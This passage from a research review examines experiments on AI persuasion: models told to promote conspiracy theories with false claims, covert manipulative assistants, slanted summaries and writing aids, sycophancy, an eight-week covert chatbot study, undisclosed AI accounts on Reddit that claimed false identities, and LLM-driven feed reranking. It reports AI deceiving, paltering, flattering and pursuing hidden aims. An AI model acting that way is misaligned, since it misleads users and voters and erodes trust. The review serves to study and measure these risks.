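| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |
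| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |

Claude lied least and raised belief most, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the margins of error overlap. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

The GPT-4o experiments also suggest that an AI can mislead people without telling many lies. About a quarter of the claims GPT-4o made in support of a theory were false, but belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find little wrong.

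Some participants were much easier to persuade than others. The estimated gap between the effects of promotion and debunking was 39 points in the most susceptible quarter and 18 in the least susceptible. People who trusted AI more shifted further in either direction, while frequent users of AI shifted less. Political affiliation made no reliable difference.

Costello and colleagues corrected the false beliefs before participants left. They told people that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI then rebutted its claims one by one. Among those who had talked to the unprotected GPT-4o, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. This shows that people hadn't become attached to their new beliefs within a few minutes, but a correction might not work weeks later, or without an admission that the first AI may have lied. Someone running a real campaign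 of deception wouldn't correct the false beliefs or admit that the AI may have lied.

### Why debunking works

Debunking could succeed because of the evidence, or because people defer to a machine, enjoy a patient listener or give in when faced with a lot of text. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these possible causes one at a time. Their two experiments had 2,193 American participants, most of whom believed strongly in a conspiracy theory. The average belief rating was about 81 out of 100. The table gives the main results with GPT-4.

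| Conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than standard debunking. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8. A conversation about something unrelated lowered it by only 1.4, so the larger drops can't be explained by people simply giving more moderate answers the second time.

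When it couldn't use facts, the model told more stories, used more metaphors and appealed more to empathy. These methods had about a third of the effect it achieved when it could use facts. They weren't necessarily manipulative, and a model instructed to exploit fear or insecurity might have done better.

The short replies contained about a third fewer claims than the long ones and worked at least as well. This counts slightly against the idea that claim density drives persuasion, but the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out the small loss the idea predicts.

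Debunking worked better on people who trusted AI more, but across this and earlier experiments, people with fairly low trust still moved about 11 points more than a comparison group. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that people could debunk conspiracy theories about as well as an AI if they had the same evidence to hand. Having that evidence ready is hard for a human because believers can bring up any of hundreds of theories, each with its own supposed proofs.

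### Does trickery beat plain argument?

A direct test of psychological tricks would give two assistants the same goal and allow only one of them to manipulate. Sabour and colleagues' experiment wasn't such a test, because their honest assistant had no product to promote. The comparison of two versions of Gemini comes closer, and the version instructed to manipulate had at most a modest advantage on most measures. Neither experiment supports the idea that psychological tricks make an AI far more persuasive than simply arguing one side does.

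Lying seems to help an AI more when it promotes a false theory than when it debunks one, because there is much less accurate material to support the theory. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting theories, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them. It debunked them about as well as it did without the instruction. Deception therefore may not make an AI more persuasive in general, but it lets the AI make a false claim seem about as well supported as a true one.

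That could matter a good deal in a dispute about facts, such as whether an election was fraudulent. The side with better evidence would normally have an advantage, but an AI that invents evidence could remove much of that advantage. The harm would be different in a dispute mainly about values, where either side can make a strong case without lying.

As in the experiments on overt persuasion, people responded more to reasons than to emotional methods but were poor at filtering out false reasons.

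### Whether people noticed

Sabour and colleagues did not directly ask participants whether they suspected a hidden motive, but some mentioned one in their comments. In the purchase decisions, 5 of the 38 people who talked to the manipulative assistant without a list of tactics did so, compared with 11 of the 38 who talked to the manipulative assistant with the list and none of the 40 who talked to the neutral assistant. Explicit tactics may make manipulation easier to spot, but the difference between the two manipulative assistants could be due to chance. For emotional problems, at most a tenth of any group mentioned a hidden motive. Most people in every group described their assistant as helpful.

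Participants in the Gemini experiments rated whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective view. On policy, the average rating was 3.7 out of 5 for the version with only a covert goal and 3.5 for the version with instructions to manipulate. Both versions had been told to argue for one side. Participants found the chatbot less balanced on supplements, where the averages were about 2.5 and 2.6.

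The conspiracy experiments produced the most worrying ratings. People found GPT-4o about equally unbiased whether it was promoting a theory or debunking one, but they thought its arguments were stronger and reported learning more when it was promoting one. This may be partly because it was encouraging a suspicion they already had. When all four experiments are combined, however, people rated the AI higher overall for debunking, so it isn't clear that deceptive systems generally make a better impression.

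### From beliefs to posts and money

In the experiment with four advanced models, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Grok or Gemini promoted the theory, the proportion who would probably share a supportive post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

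Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. The increases of almost 9 points with Claude and Grok narrowly missed statistical significance, so promotion may well have had a real but smaller effect. Caution about posting protects elections less than it protects public discussion, because ballots are secret and a belief that voters would be embarrassed to share could still affect their vote.

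Nobody published a post, and nobody in Sabour and colleagues' experiment spent any money. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to real consequences by letting participants risk or give up part of a bonus. On investments, 60% to 62% of those who had talked to the model staked some of the bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. On policy, the share willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to about 40%. Donations rose from 12% to 15%, which could be due to chance. Neither version of the model made people significantly more willing to pay for a supplement or consult a health adviser. So talking to a model changed people's opinions more reliably than it got them to act on those opinions.

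### Instructed models and deployed ones

In all the experiments on manipulation and conspiracy theories, researchers told the models what to aim for. Companies don't normally instruct shopping assistants to recommend scams. The experiments therefore show what someone could make a model do, but not how often assistants behave this way in ordinary use.

Akbulut and colleagues used conversations with simulated users to estimate roughly how often a model uses manipulative cues. When they told the model only to help someone reach a decision about a policy, 1.9% of its replies contained one of the eight cues they tracked. That rose to 22.3% when they gave it a covert goal and 64.5% when they told it to use the cues. The true rate in ordinary use could be lower than 1.9%, because simulated users drew out cues more than twice as often as real ones and some of the 1.9% may be counting errors. But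 the eight cues don't include flattery or selective use of facts, the faults one would most expect from a model trained to win approval.

Models also differ in how often they obey. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 21% of the conversations where it had been told to, compared with 88% to 97% for the other three models. An operator who wanted to mislead people could choose a more compliant model. Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that the operator wouldn't need training in psychology, since a few sentences about a hidden aim and the user's weaknesses were enough.

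Because the choices were imaginary, the measured effect could be larger or smaller than it would be in practice. Participants had nothing to lose by taking bad advice, and they couldn't look up the unnamed products, whereas a real customer might search for reviews and discover the scam. But participants had known their assistant for less than an hour, while people may have relied on a real one for months. Researchers can't ethically settle this by causing people serious losses, so the gap of about 30 percentage points is better evidence that a hidden aim can do harm than of how much it would do outside an experiment.

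## Experiments with slant that users do not notice

In experiments, slanted summaries, writing help and conversations have usually moved people's views or choices. Many participants did not notice the slant, and some accepted the result even after a warning. The shifts are mostly smaller than those from a chatbot built to persuade, but slant can influence people who would never agree to debate an AI.

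### Summaries that change the tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise Amazon product reviews and news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26% of cases.

The researchers then asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read AI summaries said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62% more likely, although both the university and the paper's abstract describe it as 32% more likely. People who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

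These are worst-case figures, because Alessa and colleagues used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), such summaries made up only about 4% of the review summaries from four models. If the other 96% had no effect, the summaries would raise purchases by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. For three of the four models, changes that made a product look better were about as common as changes that made it look worse, so they would largely cancel out over many products.

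Some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors. The labelling model agreed with the reviewer's own star rating 92% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would give different labels to a review and a perfectly faithful summary about 15% of the time, which is close to the rate measured for three of the models on Amazon reviews. The errors probably aren't independent, because a review that is hard to label tends to produce a summary that is hard to label in the same way.

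The experiment also had no group that read accurate summaries, so people may have preferred a short text to a long one. Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, found in a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com that AI summaries increased actual purchases. The increase could have come from flattering summaries or from the time that summaries save.

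Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that its tone differs from the original's, just as each student given Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem saw only one wording.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Most research on slanted writing help builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI assistant set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the posts. The assistant's slant affected what people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Fewer than 30% of them detected the bias, according to the International AI Safety Report.

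*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. When an opinionated assistant suggests text as people type, they spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the AI's. Someone who accepts half a sentence about social media helping lonely people then has to finish it, perhaps with an example from their own life, and may persuade themselves in the process.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended the research to other issues in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). In two experiments with more than 2,500 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence. Warning them about possible bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the effect, which fits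 the idea that the act of writing contributes to it.

### Ordinary assistants make writers seem more extreme

The researchers added the slant in those experiments, but Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek without adding any. Each of 1,501 British adults gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a full paragraph. One of the models then wrote a paragraph from one of these three versions, and the person could edit it until it reflected their view. Other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

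Writers changed the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%. Readers rated the AI-assisted writers' political opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 0 to 100 scale, and rated the writers 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme.

Not knowing about this tendency doesn't seem to explain why the writers accepted the text. Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and warned some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warned writers edited the text no more often than the others and liked it no less. Even with the warning, they may not have noticed the change in their own paragraph.

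The evidence that the AI misrepresented people is weaker than the word "distorts" implies. The researchers compared the AI's paragraph with the writer's own, which may have been a poor guide to the writer's opinion. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their view better. The AI also raised apparent confidence most for people whose own writing seemed unsure, by about 18 points for those near the bottom, compared with under 3 for those near the top. Some of the people who seemed unsure may hold firm views but write timidly, while others may really be unsure, and the AI made both groups sound much the same.

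The developers could reduce the problem, but writers might then like the AI's text less. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. Generating several drafts and choosing the one predicted to match the writer's stance most closely cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text to their own fell from 59% to 49%.

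Röttger and colleagues also had 7,996 people read paragraphs written by humans and by AI. The AI's paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones. The whole advantage came from paragraphs where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. The researchers take this as evidence that the distortion itself persuades, but the AI changed impressions most where the human paragraph was weak and therefore easier to outperform.

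This sort of slant exaggerates the position a person already holds. It could make a public debate look more bitter than it is, but it would not obviously favour either side in a vote.

### Talking to a model that leans one way

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had people form opinions on policy questions and divide a public budget with the help of a model. Those given a partisan model were significantly more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its bias, even if they supported the other party. People who knew more about AI were affected slightly less, but the correlation was weak and they differ from others in many ways, so this is only slight evidence that teaching people about AI would help.

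A recent experiment shows that a model may not need a partisan set-up. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain, before and after the experiment, whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In between, most talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers assigned the model one of two opposing positions or no position, and never told it to persuade anyone. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

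| Position assigned to GPT-4o | Shift compared with the control group, on a 0 to 100 scale | Conversations in which it offered new evidence | Conversations in which it addressed the person's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 9.6 points towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| None | 3.7 points towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
| Feminism has gone too far | 3.8 points towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

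With no assigned position, the model moved people about as far in one direction as it moved them in the other when told to hold the opposite view. It was also much worse at arguing for "too far". When it was assigned that position and the other person disagreed, it addressed their reasons in only a quarter of conversations and tended to hedge or change the subject. A debating tool that assigns the same model to both sides of a question could therefore still be unfair to one of them.

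Frantzi and colleagues think the difference reflects a lean the model acquired in training. There may also be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far, or people may have felt some pressure to give the more respectable answer after discussing the subject. The experiment covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

Participants rated the three versions as about equally persuasive, although one had moved opinions more than twice as far as the others.

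### Agreement and certainty

The voice experiment also tested whether flattery makes a chatbot persuasive. Based on the transcripts, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified GPT-4o as sycophantic in 98% of conversations where it had no assigned position and in 87% of the rest. People rated sycophantic conversations as more pleasant, more in line with their own views and more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than in other conversations.

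That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random. The margin of error runs from about −5 to +4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, so sycophancy could have produced as large a shift as the model with no assigned position did.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes two experiments in which about 1,600 people considered personal conflicts, in one experiment a real one from their own lives. Cheng and colleagues assigned each participant either an AI that readily took their side or one that did not. People whose AI agreed with them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic responses as better and trusted the AI more.

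The two results are compatible. Frantzi and colleagues measured which position people held on a public issue, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how sure people were of their own conduct. People can notice that the chatbot agrees with them, take this as a sign of good judgment, and become more certain of their conduct.

### Repeated use

Most of these experiments involved a single session. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied the effect of seeing an AI's answers repeatedly. In one experiment, participants judged whether a set of faces looked sad or happy on the whole, and leaned slightly towards "sad". The researchers trained an AI on those judgments, and it leaned further towards "sad". New participants who worked with the AI then became more biased themselves.

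Training an AI for accuracy can turn a slight bias in people's judgments into a strong one. If people call 53% of ambiguous pictures sad, and a model cannot distinguish those from the rest, it makes the fewest errors by calling all of them sad. People added to the effect by giving the AI's answers more weight than they gave to another person's. Across the experiments, which had 1,401 participants, the AI amplified biases significantly more than other people did, and participants often underestimated its influence on them.

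Political opinions may be much more resistant to this process than judgments about whether a blurred set of faces looks sad. Few people have a stake in the faces, while political opinions come with loyalties and rival sources. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that people always grow more guarded with practice, at least when nothing reveals the AI's errors.

### When AI edits what people say to one another

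People can also absorb a slant without using AI themselves, by reading posts that others wrote with its help. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve people's posts, or to turn people's arguments into posts, while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Software then scored how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic.

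The models often shifted the stance anyway. In the paper's invented example, a cautious remark that AI "might be a useful tool" in schools becomes a call to embrace it. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* lists shifts in favour of gun control, legal marijuana and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. Switching providers would therefore not remove the tilt, and the shifts from rival models would not cancel out.

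Some of the measured shift may come from a more cheerful tone. When Google's Gemma model improved posts on six topics, it moved them in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and of every other topic except atheism. Röttger and colleagues also found that AI makes writers seem friendlier and more optimistic, so the scoring software may sometimes have counted a pleasant tone as support. But tone can't explain the shift against the death penalty. And when Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the models conservative instructions, the lean in favour of abortion weakened and sometimes reversed, as one would expect if the scores measured political stance.

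The opinions a model gives when asked only roughly predict the slant of its edits, with a correlation of 0.41. On atheism, for example, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to make people's posts less favourable.

Platforms can change which way an AI model leans, perhaps without meaning to. X's "Explain this post" feature uses its model Grok to add background to users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's statements supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time, an estimated gap of 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38).

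The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only the guideline that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives" made a significant difference to the gap. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a user who read it would have struggled to predict the result. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the posts dated from 2016 and covered a single issue, and another model classified Grok's statements.

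### How small shifts could accumulate in a network

To find out what such edits might do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of how people influence one another. Everyone has a starting opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, they combine it with the opinions their contacts seem to hold:

new opinion = λ × own starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of contacts' edited opinions

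Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that people keep on their starting opinion. In the simplest version, the AI moves every expressed opinion x part of the way towards a fixed point ν:

edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose the average opinion starts at 40 on a 0 to 100 scale, λ is 0.3, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80. After one round of editing, the average post reads as 44. This shifts people's opinions part of the way, so their real average rises to 42.8. They then write new posts, which the AI also edits, and their average rises to 44.6, then 45.7, and settles at 47.6. Without the AI it would have stayed at 40. The editing has the same effect as giving everyone an extra contact whose opinion is always 80.

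The final shift is 7.6 points, or 1.9 times the 4 points added by one round of editing. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the general formula is

final shift = shift from one round of editing × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Weight on own starting opinion | Multiplier | Final shift when one round of editing adds 4 points |
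|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 18.9 points |
| 30% | 1.9 | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 0.9 | 3.6 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.6 points |

If people give at least half the weight to their own starting opinion, the network shrinks the shift instead of amplifying it.

The researchers also ran simulations on part of Twitter's real network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, and on parts of Facebook and Google Plus. They estimated the AI's edits from how Gemma had edited real posts. When 60% of users relied on the AI, the average opinion on abortion moved towards the side it favoured in every setting they tried. The shifts were largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side, which is also when a shift in opinion can most easily change the result of a vote.

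In the most extreme setting, the final shift was 8.9 times the effect of one round of editing. That ratio could be high because the effect of one round was small, so it doesn't by itself mean that opinions moved far.

### What the simulation assumes

Only the links between users come from a real network. The researchers assigned opinions to users at random, although friends usually resemble one another, and they chose the levels of stubbornness. Several other assumptions probably make the effect larger than it would be in practice:

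- The users who adopt the AI let it edit everything they post, and never reject or correct an edit.
- Readers take an edited post as the author's real opinion, even if half of what they read has the same polished style.
- The main model leaves out news, campaigns and conversations away from the platform.

The model could also underestimate the effect, because it leaves out AI summaries, search answers and chatbots that lean the same way. Platforms can change their plans quickly as well. In 2026, LinkedIn withdrew a tool for improving posts that it had offered for more than two years.

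Röttger and colleagues' results support the simple formula's assumption that AI-assisted text moves readers. They fit less well with its assumption that everyone moves towards a single point, because readers saw AI-assisted writers as more extreme in the direction those writers already leaned. If both effects occur, the average could shift less than the formula implies.

In the model, people also never lose their starting opinions, so the average in the example would drift back to 40 if the platform switched the tool off. Real people might forget what they used to think, or notice the trend and resist it, but the model doesn't allow for either.

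The simulation therefore shows that small edits can add up under stated conditions. It can't show that they have done so on any platform. It also can't show how long this would take, because a step in the model does not correspond to a fixed length of time. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users. A platform could, for instance, offer the tool in randomly chosen communities and compare opinions there with those in other communities a year later.

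### Does failing to notice mean being manipulated?

People fail to notice most of what influences them, including things that make them better informed. Someone who reads an accurate article about rail fares may hold a different opinion a month later and have no idea where it came from. Influence that people fail to notice is therefore not necessarily manipulation.

Slant that users do not notice is not necessarily manipulation, since the definitions require a hidden objective or a deliberate attempt to subvert someone's reasoning. An assistant that researchers have secretly set up to praise social media plausibly meets both conditions. GPT-4o with no assigned position and Gemma when used to improve a post meet neither, unless somebody chose the slant. But accidental slant in a popular tool could affect a close vote more than deliberate slant in a tool that few people use.

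Participants' answers about whether they noticed bias can also mislead. If an assistant praises social media, a person who already likes it may agree and describe the assistant as balanced. Researchers would record that as a failure to notice bias, even though the person had noticed everything the assistant wrote.

In the two writing studies, warning people about possible bias did not weaken the assistants' influence, which suggests that the influence did not depend on people being unaware of that possibility. This doesn't make the influence fair, because a general warning doesn't tell people what to correct. Someone who knows that a summary may be slanted, for example, still doesn't know what it leaves out.

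Researchers could instead show people what the AI changed, such as by putting the original review beside the summary, and then ask whether they stand by their decision. Röttger and colleagues came close to this test, since their writers had just written their own paragraph and still mostly chose the AI's. A buyer who wants a refund after seeing the original review has a much stronger complaint than a writer who compares both versions and keeps the AI's.

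## Field experiments in everyday settings

In the most direct test so far, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks barely changed people's political views, while a single open conversation changed them about ten times as much. Some social media experiments have found stronger influence than the covert chatbot had. These results are easier to reconcile if we separate how strongly people respond to a message from how often they see it.

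### Eight weeks with a covert advocate

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot built for the study. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's original view of it without disclosing that aim.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
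- The last group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

| | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The gap between the two methods is about tenfold on the first measure and twentyfold on the second, though the second ratio is rough because the 1 is rounded. If opinions followed a bell curve and everyone moved by 0.36 SD, at most 14% of people would change their answer to a yes-or-no question. The 21 points therefore suggest that many participants started close to the dividing line between yes and no, or that some moved a long way.

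The covert effect is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. With three equal groups and no dropouts, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 SD. Researchers can narrow that margin by adjusting for people's original views. Even without the adjustment, the top of the range would be about 0.12 SD, only a third of the overt effect.

The overt conversation probably had an advantage because it came at the end, when its arguments were still fresh. If its effect faded over a month as much as Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain, it would fall to 0.13 to 0.15 SD, still about four times the covert effect.

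### Weak persuasion or rare persuasion

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may never mention economic policy. The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the group, including any people who never discussed the subject. If those people were unaffected, then

average effect = share of people who discussed the policy × average effect on those people

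The same result can therefore describe very different chatbots:

| Share who discussed the policy | Average effect on those who did |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 100% | 0.034 SD |

If a tenth of the participants discussed the policy with the chatbot, covert persuasion worked about as well on them as open persuasion did on the other group. If everyone discussed it, covert persuasion was only a tenth as strong as open persuasion. The first possibility is more worrying, because people would ask about the policy far more often before a referendum on it.

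Chat logs could help settle this. Among people who raised the policy, researchers could compare those who had the covert chatbot with those who had the unmodified one. Comparing people who raised the policy with people who did not would be a mistake, since the first group probably cares more about politics.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots would persuade a whole population, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. The experiment does support the survey experiments on what happens once such a conversation takes place. Its effect of 0.36 SD is large, and it fits the finding in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that chatbots now persuade better than campaign advertisements. But participants were assigned to the overt conversation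 at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would have agreed to one.

Before Kalla's results came out, Simon (2026) had also argued, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that getting people's attention is the harder part of persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people who volunteer for a study may not hold their beliefs very strongly. An assistant that covertly promotes a view already has people's attention, but it has to wait until the right subject comes up.

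The small covert effect should be interpreted cautiously, partly because Kalla tested only one policy and people may be easier to move on another. But opinions on this policy were hardly fixed, since one open conversation changed 21% of answers about it, which weakens this objection.

Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may use an assistant. Whether the effect would keep growing depends on how fast it fades. If each month of covert argument added the same amount and two-fifths of the accumulated effect lasted into the next month, the total would level off at roughly 0.04 SD, about a fifth above its eight-week value. It would grow further if part of the effect never faded, as the longest follow-ups of overt persuasion suggest, or if people came to trust the assistant more.

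A shift of one percentage point could still decide a very close vote. However, Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, whereas someone trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way and could convert only opponents. If opponents were half the public, the same persuasive power would shift the total by about half a point, and only if nearly everyone used the slanted assistant.

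A slant on that scale would be hard to hide from researchers, who can put the same questions to the assistant from many accounts. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of this kind in five states just before the American midterm elections. In the audit, 160 people asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two other models then rated the answers for partisan slant.

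With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point rating scale. This figure measures the change in the answers, not in readers' views. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The analysis is preliminary, but it suggests that personalisation in ChatGPT currently slightly favours what the user already thinks, which is the opposite direction to Kalla's covert chatbot. Such effects would largely cancel out in an evenly divided electorate.

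### Hidden accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted 1,532 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. Users award a mark called a delta to a reply that changes their view, so the researchers could measure success without a survey.

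According to *How Far Did They Go?*, Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed's analysis of the comments, the system drafted sixteen replies to each post, a model compared them, and the account posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others were tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. A third kind came from a model trained on past replies that had earned deltas.

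The Zurich team claimed that its AI comments changed minds more often than human comments did (Gülen, 2025, *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade*). The team's draft paper, *Can AI change your view?*, reported a success rate three to six times that of human commenters.

This claim is hard to assess because the researchers never published a full paper. Human commenters chose which posts to reply to and when, so the human figure isn't a proper control group. A delta may also mark only a small concession, and it doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a week later. Some forum members also questioned whether the researchers could be sure they had been talking to humans.

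The experiment ended before the outcry over it, according to the timeline in *How Far Did They Go?*, although the paper also repeats the common description of it as halted after an outcry. The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished, and the moderators made it public on 26 April. Members objected that they had never consented, that software had profiled them, and that the accounts had used invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

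Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, which is how Jaidka and Ahmed could study them. They had a Llama model label the tactics in each one:

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the person or corrected them | 93% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a study | 75% |
| Conceded a point or agreed in part | 73% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 65% |
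| Used a vivid case to suggest that something is common | 44% |
| Claimed an identity in the first person | 43% |
| Claimed formal training or expertise | 4% |

An AI has no childhood, job or nationality, so every identity it claimed for itself was false. Comments that made such claims count as manipulation under any definition researchers use, even if the rest of the argument was sound. The AI also often cited outside sources, which fits the evidence from open conversations that chatbots persuade largely by supplying claims.

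Some of the other results are less well supported. Jaidka and Ahmed report that 46% of comments targeted the identity of the person they addressed, but their examples include comments that merely mentioned teenagers or American tourists, so the true share is probably lower. They also describe confirmation bias as especially common, although they found it in 24% of comments, behind four other biases. They compare the AI's style with human comments from earlier research, not from the same discussions.

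The analysis doesn't test which tactics earned deltas. A false story about being a nurse could have made a comment more persuasive, made no difference or put the reader off. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign comments with and without the story, and they couldn't now do that on the forum without asking its members first.

The Reddit result and Kalla's conflict less than they appear to. Both AIs hid their aim, but people on r/ChangeMyView had chosen the subject, written down their opinion and asked strangers to argue against it. The hidden accounts could also join a new discussion at any time, while Kalla's chatbot had to wait until someone happened to mention one particular policy.

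### Feeds that choose what people see

Social media companies use AI models to rank posts, typically by predicting which ones each user will like, reply to or spend time on. Researchers test how these rankings influence people by changing them for randomly chosen users.

The largest of these experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) showed thousands of users posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes barely changed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) also describes strong effects on what people saw and did in the 2020 experiments. *Radicalization Kinetics under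 Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) describes the effect of such feed changes on attitudes as small.

In the first of two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to install a browser extension during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An LLM identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved those posts up the feed for some volunteers and down for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

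This experiment didn't need the company's cooperation. That helps independent researchers, but it also means that anyone who controls a browser extension or app could use an LLM to favour one side's posts. Users would still be reading real people's posts, so fact-checking individual posts wouldn't reveal the selection.

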